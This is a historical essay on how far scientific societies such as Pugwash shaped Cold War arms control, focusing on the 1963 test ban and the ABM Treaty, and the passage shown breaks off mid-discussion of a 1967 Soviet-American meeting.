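# When scientific societies shape international technology agreements, and when they only lend them legitimacy

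## What would show that a scientific society changed a treaty?

Scientific societies are standing organisations through which scientists act together, such as national academies, professional associations and conference series. Since 1945 many have tried to influence how states jointly govern dangerous technologies, first nuclear weapons, then missile defence, ozone-destroying chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. A technology regime is the set of treaties, standards, bodies and habits by which states govern a technology together. When one forms, scientists often receive a good share of the credit.

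*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a comment published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, cited the track record of scientist-led venues on shared global problems as a reason to expect them to help with AI safety. It also warned that policymakers can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise for their own ends. A scientific society may change what governments agree to, or it may only lend legitimacy, making a decision already taken look sound or impartial without changing its content. Scientists attend the meetings and receive credit in both cases, so their presence is weak evidence that they changed the agreement.

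The best known of the four organisations that recur in the Cold War cases is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings on nuclear arms. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, trace the conferences to 9 July 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London a statement signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein. The statement, known as the Russell-Einstein manifesto, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race and called on scientists to confer. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Attendance remained by invitation only, and the organisers hoped that participants would pass ideas discreetly to their own governments. Pugwash was therefore an early case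 of Track II dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts from rival countries who do not represent their governments.

The Federation of American Scientists began in 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, to organise physicists around the politics of the bomb, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. Both are independent in that they choose their own leaders and positions.

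The Soviet Academy of Sciences was a state-affiliated society that got its money and its permission to act from the government and the ruling party. It was also powerful. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who was Pugwash's first secretary general, recalled in an interview with Spencer, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, that a vice-president of the Academy led the Soviet delegation in 1957 and that the Academy had some responsibility for military research.

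### Where experts can enter

A treaty usually passes through five stages, and scientists have different opportunities to influence it at each. First, a government or international body has to put the problem on its agenda. Scientists can help by measuring a danger and publicising it. Diplomats then negotiate a text on instructions from their governments. Experts may sit on the delegations, write background papers or settle a technical point that is holding up the talks. Signing the treaty commits leaders publicly, but in most arms control treaties it does not yet fully bind the state, and scientists can do little at this stage.

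In ratification, a state formally accepts the obligation, often after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and scientists testify on both sides. An agreement can fail at this stage. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. The last stage, upkeep, is ongoing and includes amendment, periodic review and verification (checking that other parties are keeping the agreement).

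Different bodies may matter at different stages of the same problem. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, studied United Nations talks on space debris, the dead satellites and rocket parts that threaten working spacecraft. He credits non-governmental groups, including the International Astronautical Federation, with helping to put debris on the agenda, and a governmental committee that coordinates space agencies with influencing the guidelines that a UN committee later adopted. He also distinguishes direct access, where experts take part in the decision or receive authority to make it, from indirect access, where they hold symposia and submit studies.

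Experts seem to have more influence when they are involved early. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013), a survey of the literature, reports Kal Raustiala's finding that experts persuade more easily when they shape the terms of the first debate than when they try to influence the decision itself. Anthony Zito similarly concluded that experts in the European Union have the most influence while the costs of change are still unknown. This makes credit hard to assign, because years of bargaining separate the first debate from the final text, and many other people work on the idea in that time.

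### Epistemic communities

The standard theory of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. An epistemic community, as Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share four things:

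- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what would relieve it;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

Even solid proof that scientists influenced a treaty may leave open whether their society did. A scientific society need not be an epistemic community. Physicists in one academy may agree on how to test a claim and disagree completely about missile defence. An epistemic community may also include people from several societies and a few ministries without belonging to any of them. Haas cites Diana Crane's finding, from her work on international scientific associations, that political influence often came from an expert committee, with or without links to an association, and from an informal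 network that cut across all the organisations involved.

Haas's central claim is that experts matter most when leaders are uncertain. Normally, he argues, politicians know roughly what they want and who their allies are. A crisis or an unfamiliar technical problem takes that knowledge away. Leaders cannot tell which policy would serve them and established procedures stop working, so they listen to experts who can explain causes and consequences. These experts may then define the state's interest, rule out some options and draft others. If they also obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the crisis.

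He was more careful than some of his followers. He noted that studies of science advice in the United States had found only slight and passing influence, and that politics tended to decide the outcome when experts were divided into opposing groups. He also acknowledged that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that they can blame the experts if it goes wrong. But he added that experts whom leaders consult for show may still change the policy's direction.

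Cross collects and answers several criticisms of the theory. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that it overstates experts' influence because it assumes they have access to decision makers. Toke added that governments may know more than experts about managing an uncertain situation. Krebs suspected that experts might be serving their careers or their own country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop held that experts succeed only by joining political coalitions, in which case they win by bargaining like everyone else and their knowledge explains little of their success. Dunlop also complained that Haas never settled which of the four shared features gives experts their influence.

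Cross answers Toke and Krebs on access by arguing that many epistemic communities sit partly inside government, where they have no trouble reaching decision makers. The answer is fair, but it makes credit harder to assign, since an official who belongs to the network might have pushed the same policy without it. Demortain (2017) adds to the difficulty by pointing out that international bureaucracies employ their own experts and that policy knowledge is more diffuse than the idea of a single community suggests.

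Cross's main proposal is to ask how cohesive a community is, rather than whether it exists, judging by its selection and training, the frequency and quality of its meetings, its professional norms and its common culture. She expects more cohesive groups to be more persuasive. This can be tested if someone measures cohesion before knowing who won. She also doubts that crises matter as much as the theory claims. In her view, uncertainty is normal in international politics, and experts who are invited because of a crisis may still be ignored.

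Krebs also doubted that leaders learn about the basic issues of international relations from experts, though he accepted that experts might dominate seemingly technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution. Cross answers that governments and experts often work out both kinds of question together. But her examples are mostly of development, environmental and business policy, and they do not settle the matter for nuclear weapons. A scientist who shows that inspectors could detect a secret test has answered a technical question, but a leader may have based the decision about whether to stop testing on cost or rivalry.

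### Four questions and four verdicts

Haas described the research needed to show influence as straightforward but painstaking. Investigators have to identify the members of a network and their beliefs, trace what they did, show an effect on decision makers at particular dates, name the credible alternatives that their influence closed off, and consider other explanations. He also recommended comparing countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before and after. For a treaty, this comes down to four questions:

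1. What did the officials who decided believe before the scientists reached them, and what did they believe afterwards?
2. Is there a documented path from the scientists to the decision?
3. Do rival explanations suffice without the scientists?
4. What would have happened otherwise?

A small case from health policy illustrates these questions. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, studied experts who wanted European governments to adopt health technology assessment, a formal weighing of whether a treatment justifies its cost. In Poland, these experts ran workshops for officials, some of them gained influence in the health ministry, and they then convinced the minister. Each of these steps can be traced, but there is also a rival explanation: the ministry was under pressure to comply with a European directive and needed a solution quickly. In the Czech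 Republic, a similar group pursued the same goal and failed. The comparison suggests that expertise and effort were not enough, and that the Polish experts' success may have depended just as much on the ministry's need for a solution.

Scientists' counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe this directly, but some questions about it are much easier to answer than others. It is hopeless to ask whether the Cold War would have ended without Pugwash, but whether a particular government would have accepted a particular limit in a given year anyway may be answerable if a dated negotiating position survives. The answers place each historical case, from the 1963 test ban onwards, on a four-step scale.

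| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the terms | The agreement contains limits or duties that governments would otherwise have left out, or lacks ones they would have put in | Drafts or instructions that shift after officials received the scientists' argument |
| Changed the timing or feasibility | Governments would have wanted much the same agreement, but scientists brought it forward or removed an obstacle | Officials who cite an obstacle before the scientists' work and drop it afterwards |
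| Lent legitimacy | Governments had already decided, and scientists made the decision look sound or impartial | A decision that predates the advice, with no later change in content |
| No visible effect | The surviving record shows no change in terms, timing or standing | Proposals that governments ignored, or a proper search of the files that finds nothing |

### Why the scientists' own word is not enough

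In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the Presidium of the Soviet Academy on the movement's first fifteen years. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found it in the Academy's archive. Several Pugwash proposals, Millionshchikov wrote, had later come up for examination at government level, and officials had used them in working out treaties. As Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, reports, he named six results:

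- the Limited Test Ban Treaty;
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences;
- SALT I, which capped the two superpowers' long-range missiles.

This impressive list comes from a man in a position to know. In Evangelista and colleagues, Evangelista calls the report particularly valuable but describes it as "seeking to justify continuing support from the government", so its claims are unlikely to be modest.

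The length of the list is a reason for doubt. Evangelista's chronology shows eight arms control agreements between 1963 and 1972, not counting the Biological Weapons Convention. Millionshchikov claimed five of the eight, plus the convention. One conference series may have been behind so many treaties, but it is at least as likely that Pugwash discussed nearly everything governments were discussing, so that almost any treaty would have been preceded by a Pugwash proposal. His wording fits either explanation. Even if a proposal came before a treaty and officials looked at it, they might have written the same treaty without it.

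The report still has some value because it shows that the head of the Soviet group expected the Academy's leaders to care about treaties, and it gives historians six claims to check against other records. They can compare its claim about the missile defence treaty, at least, with other testimony.

Even honest participants see only their own part of the process. Rotblat told Spencer that Pugwash talks with well-placed Soviet participants had influenced Yuri Andropov, and through him Mikhail Gorbachev, but admitted "I haven't got definite evidence". When he suggested that Pugwash had also fed Soviet thinking about purely defensive forces, Spencer answered that no Soviet source had confirmed to her that the idea came from the West. The transcript also has Rotblat giving 1982 as the year of Millionshchikov's death, but according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, an archival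 record of its arms control committee, that death delayed a US-Soviet meeting planned for 1973. Either Rotblat misremembered by about nine years or the transcriber misheard him, and both possibilities are reasons not to rely on the interview to show that Pugwash changed a treaty.

Praise from politicians is better evidence, though only slightly. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) cites acknowledgements from Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev as a sign that Pugwash's contributions mattered. But politicians lose nothing by giving thanks, and they seldom specify what would have gone differently without the society's work. The paper claims only that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly.

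The rival explanations are strong. Evangelista himself lists rough parity between the two arsenals, the economic cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and popular protest among the forces that favoured restraint. According to the publisher's summary of his book, *Unarmed Forces*, many observers think the activists' influence was negligible and give Ronald Reagan's administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Evangelista, who worked in the Soviet archives, disagrees. His argument needs evidence from such archives, but much of the nuclear record remains classified.

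### The trouble with famous successes

Most writing about scientists and treaties starts from an existing treaty and works backwards to the scientists. This method can make scientists seem to succeed every time even when they had no effect. Suppose that societies campaign for twenty agreements and governments conclude five of them for their own reasons. A historian who studies only those five will find that scientists campaigned for every one. Now suppose that governments also conclude five of another twenty agreements for which no society campaigned. The success rate is one in four with or without a campaign, so the campaigns made no difference. The historian could not have discovered this from the first five treaties alone.

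For decades, research has tended to focus on cases where experts had influence. Cross complains that most studies of epistemic communities examine a single case, usually involving scientists, without a comparison. She says Zito deliberately chose acid rain policy as an easy test because the European Union offers experts so many points of entry. Henderson, at the University of Toronto, finds the same fault in research on how governments borrow policies from one another. Scholars there concentrate on cases of adoption and disagree about what counts as a negative case. Löblová's Czech experts are therefore useful as a negative case, as are the climate talks when compared with the ozone talks, and the proposals that failed within successful negotiations.

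A society may also have influenced a treaty without leaving visible evidence. Pugwash worked through private conversation and often avoided publicity, and Kraft and colleagues cite this informality and the closed files as reasons its influence is so hard to assess. Advice that an official heard over dinner and later presented as his own may have left no written record. A finding of no visible effect therefore reflects only the available evidence, and a newly opened archive could overturn it.

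## Did scientists bring about the 1963 test ban?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, was first on Millionshchikov's list. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves underground explosions legal. Many scientists who campaigned against testing had asked for a complete ban, so anyone who credits them with the treaty also has to explain why they got only a partial one.

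### Fallout and public opinion

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), almost twice what the testers had expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, and scientists outside the government set out to check. According to Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity, and press coverage of his work increased public outrage. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling started a petition against testing, which about 11,000 scientists signed. In St. Louis a community project collected some 300,000 baby teeth and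 found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that the body absorbs much as it does calcium.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits such evidence with convincing leaders to sign. There is some truth in this, but leaders were worrying about public opinion before anyone began collecting teeth. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, quotes President Eisenhower as saying in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Scientists measured the fallout and explained its possible effects, but the *Lucky Dragon* would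 have caused an outcry without them, and it is hard to say how much of the later pressure they created.

Direct appeals to leaders went badly. In 1961 the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that most of the large tests he was planning were unnecessary. Sakharov recalled Khrushchev replying that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*). That December Pauling, in Moscow as a guest of the Soviet Academy, wrote to Khrushchev suggesting that he invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet ones (letter held at Oregon State University, 1961), much as a private American group did at a Soviet test site in 1986. But the Soviet government had rejected on-site inspection altogether four days before he wrote.

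### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Other countries can detect an explosion in the air from its sound waves, its radio pulse and the radioactive debris that drifts across borders. When an explosion is deep underground, the ground traps the debris and only the tremor travels far.

A seismometer is, at its simplest, a weight hanging from a spring inside a frame fixed to the ground. When the ground shakes, the frame moves at once, the weight lags behind, and the instrument records the difference. In the 1950s, the direction of the first movement was the best clue to whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused the shaking. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other and stations in some directions record a pull first, so one clear pull is enough to rule out an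 explosion.

The first movement of the ground can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake only if several stations surround the event and the signal is strong. The ground is always moving slightly, and this noise can hide the first movement from a small blast. When the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under Nevada in 1957, the signal was barely visible on the trace from Fairbanks, Alaska. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so more earthquakes resemble a small bomb than a large one.

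### The Geneva experts, 1958

Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to police a test ban. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent one team, led by the American physicist James Fisk. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one. The American members included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban, and Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured one, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. They were all scientists, but they sat as government delegates, and no scientific society had sent them.

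The scientists had seismic data from only one underground explosion, Rainier. From this the Western team calculated that the world would need about 650 control posts to tell 1-kiloton blasts from earthquakes, while the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides then raised the threshold to 5 kilotons and agreed on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that only an on-site inspection could settle. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville wrote that the Soviets made major political concessions by accepting so many posts and, in principle, inspection.

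The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations for a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The experts' agreement had the clearest effect of any intervention by scientists before 1963, because it removed an obstacle the president had named. His own science advisers had helped make the talks possible in March, when a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that inspectors could police a ban and that a halt would leave the United States ahead.

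The agreement began to break down within months. In October 1958 the United States finished the Hardtack II test series, which included seven underground explosions, and American seismologists concluded that small blasts were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. The Soviets rejected this, and in November 1959 both sides sent scientists back to Geneva to argue about it.

Much of the quarrel was about how to convert a bomb's yield, Y, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude, M, which measures the size of a tremor on a logarithmic scale. The Americans fitted M = 3.65 + log Y to the new data. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the other values and preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas differ by only about 0.1 for a 20-kiloton bomb but by 0.55 for a 1-kiloton bomb, which greatly changed how many earthquakes monitors would have to distinguish from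 a small blast. On the American figures, 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. The 1958 conference had assumed 10,000, and the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

The Americans also brought a theory that underground tests could be muffled. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had calculated the effect of firing a bomb in a huge cavern, at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who strongly favoured testing. The pressure would spread out before reaching the walls, so the blast would shake the surrounding rock far less. The researchers thought the signal might shrink by a factor of 300, making a 300-kiloton bomb look like a 1-kiloton one. This would be extremely difficult in practice, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. Soviet scientists dismissed the theory, and one suggested that a cavern might make the signal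 stronger.

Barth found that every scientist at the 1959 talks took his own country's side. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, joined Albert Latter of RAND, who opposed one, in defending the theory that a large cavern could muffle an underground explosion. The experts at the talks lacked the shared standards for judging claims that define Haas's epistemic communities, since they could not agree on which seismic readings to count.

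The Soviets were closer to the truth about the number of earthquakes. By 1962 a Pentagon research programme called Vela had shown that American estimates of the number of small Soviet earthquakes were much too high, a correction that secrecy had delayed. But Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had already used the inflated figures to brief him in July 1959, and the president had concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Scientific advice based on bad data had turned him away from a complete ban.

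### Black boxes

Pugwash's best-documented contribution came in September 1962, at its tenth conference, in London. Some participants signed a statement supporting sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. These would record tremors on Soviet soil without a resident foreign staff, and international personnel would visit to check them. The seal was meant to prevent tampering, because in 1958 the West had refused to rely on ordinary Soviet stations, whose records would be easy to falsify. Doing without resident staff was meant to satisfy the Soviets, who regarded permanent foreign staff as spies.

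Accounts differ on who proposed the unmanned stations. British Pugwash (2025) credits American and Russian scientists at the London meeting. Khrushchev called the idea a British proposal. President Kennedy at first singled out the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney, but two months later he described it as a Soviet proposal that some Americans had discussed. If his later account was right, the Soviet government may have been using Pugwash to test its own idea. American officials had talked about unmanned stations in the Soviet Union as early as May 1960, so the idea probably did not originate at the London meeting.

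The conference did get its suggestions to both leaders quickly. Khrushchev mentioned the conference in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September, three weeks after it closed. Kennedy replied that the suggestions were "interesting" but that some inspections would still be necessary (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). In December Khrushchev named three places where the Soviet Union might accept stations. The same month, a British minister told Parliament that such stations could help but could not identify every event (Hansard, 1962).

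Khrushchev also believed that the United States had agreed to the proposal. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, corrected him, writing that the American signers had spoken only for themselves, had not consulted responsible officials and included no seismologists. Pugwash's informality had made it easy for Moscow to mistake a private opinion for an official one. The Soviet side had at least some expertise in seismology. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) lists Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist who had taken part in the 1959 talks, as a participant in the smaller Pugwash conference in Cambridge the week before.

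Kennedy's main technical objection was that the three sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where the stations would be most useful. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. By January 1963, the two governments were bargaining over where to place instruments that a Pugwash meeting had recommended four months earlier.

### How many inspections?

The boxes were supposed to reduce the need for inspections, and the two sides had been haggling over that number since 1960.

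| Date | American position, inspections per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| By March 1963 | 7 | No more than 3 |
| July 1963 | Underground tests left out | All concessions on inspection withdrawn |

The United States initially based the number of inspections it wanted on estimates of how many unidentified events would occur each year. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained that it wanted one inspection for every five such events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections, and the Americans allowed for up to 100, which gave 20. Better seismology justified some of the later cuts, but by 1963 both governments were mostly bargaining. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the American demand had fallen to seven,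 and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to accept five.

Khrushchev thought he had already met the American demand on inspections. He told Kennedy in December 1962 that he was offering two or three because Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four would be enough. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied this and insisted that he had never gone below eight to ten. His interpreter supported the denial. But Dean also wrote that he decided to say what "small" meant only after Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier asked for a "small" number.

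Scientists may have added to the confusion. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, joined Dean for a private talk with Kuznetsov in a Geneva hotel room in August 1962. *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, the U.S. State Department cable reporting the talk, expressed confidence that neither side now misunderstood the other. Some accounts hold that Wiesner separately hinted to Fedorov that a low Soviet offer could open the way to a compromise. That is possible, but the evidence is much weaker than for the Dean conversation, for which each government wrote down its own version.

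A misunderstanding could explain why Khrushchev was so angry in March 1963, when he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, but it is probably not why there was no complete test ban. Besides the seemingly small gap between three and five inspections, the two sides had not settled how inspectors would work or who could refuse them. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner worried that Washington itself had no clear position on many of these points. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and better seismometers could not have removed that fear.

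### Why underground tests stayed legal

Leaders avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban, since only those required inspectors. Each country could monitor the air, space and the oceans with its own equipment. A ban in those three environments would also end most of the fallout, the public's main concern. Weapons laboratories could continue testing underground, which made the ban easier for the American military to accept.

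The idea of a partial ban was several years old, and some of its early advocates wanted to keep testing. In September 1958 Teller asked for a partial ban that would permit underground tests too small for the monitoring system to detect. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a ban on atmospheric tests alone in January 1959, and Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version of it that April. On 27 August 1962, six days before the London Pugwash conference opened, the United States and Britain presented a full draft covering all three environments, which Khrushchev rejected.

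Khrushchev's reasons for changing his mind in 1963 seem to have been political. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China's nuclear programme, and the Soviet leadership was quarrelling with China and worried about West Germany getting the bomb. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had acted as a go-between, meeting Khrushchev secretly to get past the inspection dispute. Khrushchev endorsed a three-environment ban in a speech on 2 July. He settled the main point with the American and British envoys on 15 July, and the deal included neither inspections nor the black boxes.

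### Teller and the Senate

Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, testified that the treaty would hold back American weapons research, especially on missile defence. Two other former directors of Livermore, Herbert York and Harold Brown, supported it. Senators could find an eminent weapons physicist to support either view. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, had already complained that Teller was not "talking as a technical man" on the subject.

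The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, probably mattered more, since their opposition could have defeated the treaty. They approved it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. The government also spent at least $1.6 billion by 1993 keeping ships, laboratories and Pacific test sites ready in case it resumed atmospheric tests. On 24 September 1963, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more votes in favour than it needed.

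The historian Paul Rubinson argues that the contest between rival experts weakened both the treaty and the scientists' own authority. There is good evidence that it damaged their authority. After 1959 each government could dismiss the other's seismologists as partisans, and Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping to plant spies. The claim about the treaty needs more qualification, because underground testing would probably have survived even if the physicists had all agreed. The Joint Chiefs wanted tests in every environment for the sake of nuclear superiority, and Khrushchev did not want foreigners looking around. Doubts about detection did give opponents of a complete ban a respectable argument, and the mistaken earthquake counts made it look stronger than it was.

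### What Pugwash can claim

Gronlund writes that Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty, and British Pugwash writes that the 1962 London conference influenced its signing. Both accounts get dates wrong. British Pugwash puts the signing in October instead of August, and Gronlund lists Einstein as a signatory of Pauling's petition, which came two years after Einstein's death. More importantly, the "black box" proposal they have in mind was for policing underground tests, which the treaty does not cover. The proposal reached Kennedy and Khrushchev and briefly changed what they bargained about, but that negotiation failed, and the text that succeeded it had been proposed before the London conference met.

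Pugwash therefore rates *no visible effect* on this treaty, the lowest verdict on the scale. That could change if Soviet files showed that conversations at Pugwash helped persuade Khrushchev in 1963. Scientists outside Pugwash have a better claim to have *changed the timing or feasibility* of a ban. The government experts of 1958 made formal negotiations possible, and the researchers who tracked fallout helped make atmospheric testing politically difficult. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, calls the result an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty, and scientists contributed most to it on the environmental question.

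## Did American scientists talk the Soviet Union out of missile defence?

Pugwash has a stronger claim to credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. An anti-ballistic missile is meant to destroy a nuclear missile or its warhead in flight. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, dates strong Soviet interest in missile defence to the 1940s and 1950s. Yet under the treaty, Soviet leaders agreed to leave nearly all of their country without missile defences.

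The explanation that credits scientists has four steps. American scientists first concluded that missile defences were dangerous. They then persuaded senior Soviet scientists of this, at Pugwash conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. The Soviet scientists took the argument to their leaders, and the leaders accepted limits because of it. The evidence is good for the first step, fairly good for the second and weak for the last two.

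### How a defence could make war more likely

It may seem strange to object to a weapon that only destroys other weapons. The American scientists had two reasons.

They expected defences to speed up the arms race. Suppose country A thinks it can deter country B if it can land 200 warheads there, so it keeps exactly 200. B then installs 300 interceptors. A cannot find out how well they work, so it cautiously assumes that each will stop one warhead, and it builds 300 more. If war comes and the interceptors stop only 100 warheads, 400 land on B, twice as many as B faced before it had a defence.

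They also thought that defences would reward whoever struck first. Suppose that each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and that a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. Without defences, the victim could fire back the other 200 and devastate the attacker, so neither country gains by attacking. If each country had a defence that could stop 200 warheads, the attacker would stop the whole retaliation, while a country that waited might face 1,000 warheads, 800 of which would get through. In a crisis, each government would know that the other could also see the advantage of striking first.

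The argument assumes that nobody can build a nearly perfect defence and that adding warheads is easier than stopping them. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, accepted that defences might help if both countries scrapped their offensive missiles, because they could stop the few that one side had secretly kept. But he thought defences would be extremely unsettling if each country kept a small force for deterrence.

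Some evidence supported the first effect. By 1967 the United States was developing missiles that carried several warheads each, known as MIRVs, and American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that this was a response to Soviet defences. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet aerospace engineer, replied that engineers would keep improving missiles whatever the other side did about defence, although he agreed that defences could affect the number of missiles. He seems to have been at least partly right. After the treaty neither country built a nationwide defence, but the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly.

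### An American idea

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the argument to what Haas calls an epistemic community, in this case an American one. Its members included physicists who had advised presidents, economists such as Thomas Schelling and civilian strategists from RAND. Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of how the country might survive a nuclear attack. The study convinced him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. In 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out.

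Most studies of epistemic communities look at international networks, but Adler stresses that this one was national. Its members developed the theory at home, and the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations. The theory then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Adler also describes the community as a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals, a looser group than Haas's definition suggests.

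The scientists were more united on missile defence than they had been on the test ban. The strategist Herman Kahn complained that about nine in ten of those who normally spoke in public on defence opposed ABMs.

Adler's account allows for more than one way the scientists' theory could have reached Moscow. If the American government had adopted it, Soviet leaders could have learned it from American officials without Pugwash.

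### Persuading Millionshchikov

American scientists presented the case against missile defence to their Soviet colleagues at the twelfth Pugwash conference, which opened in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann contributed a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical.

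The two sides soon had another forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a small group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had set up under the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. The Ford Foundation paid for it, and Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. The talks were off the record, and missile defence was among the subjects.

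Evangelista uses these contacts to argue that the scientists had influence. Two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after the informal meetings of 1964 thought the meetings had made him sympathetic to their view. Von Hippel goes further in *Arms Control Physics* and credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government.

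The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential record of the study group's meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, makes the conversion look slower, or at least less complete. Millionshchikov recalled hearing Ruina's proposal in 1964 and said that the Soviet side had opposed it without thinking it needed analysis. He said that memories of the Second World War were too vivid, and that a ban on defences alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves". Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, explained at length why improving defences was perfectly moral.

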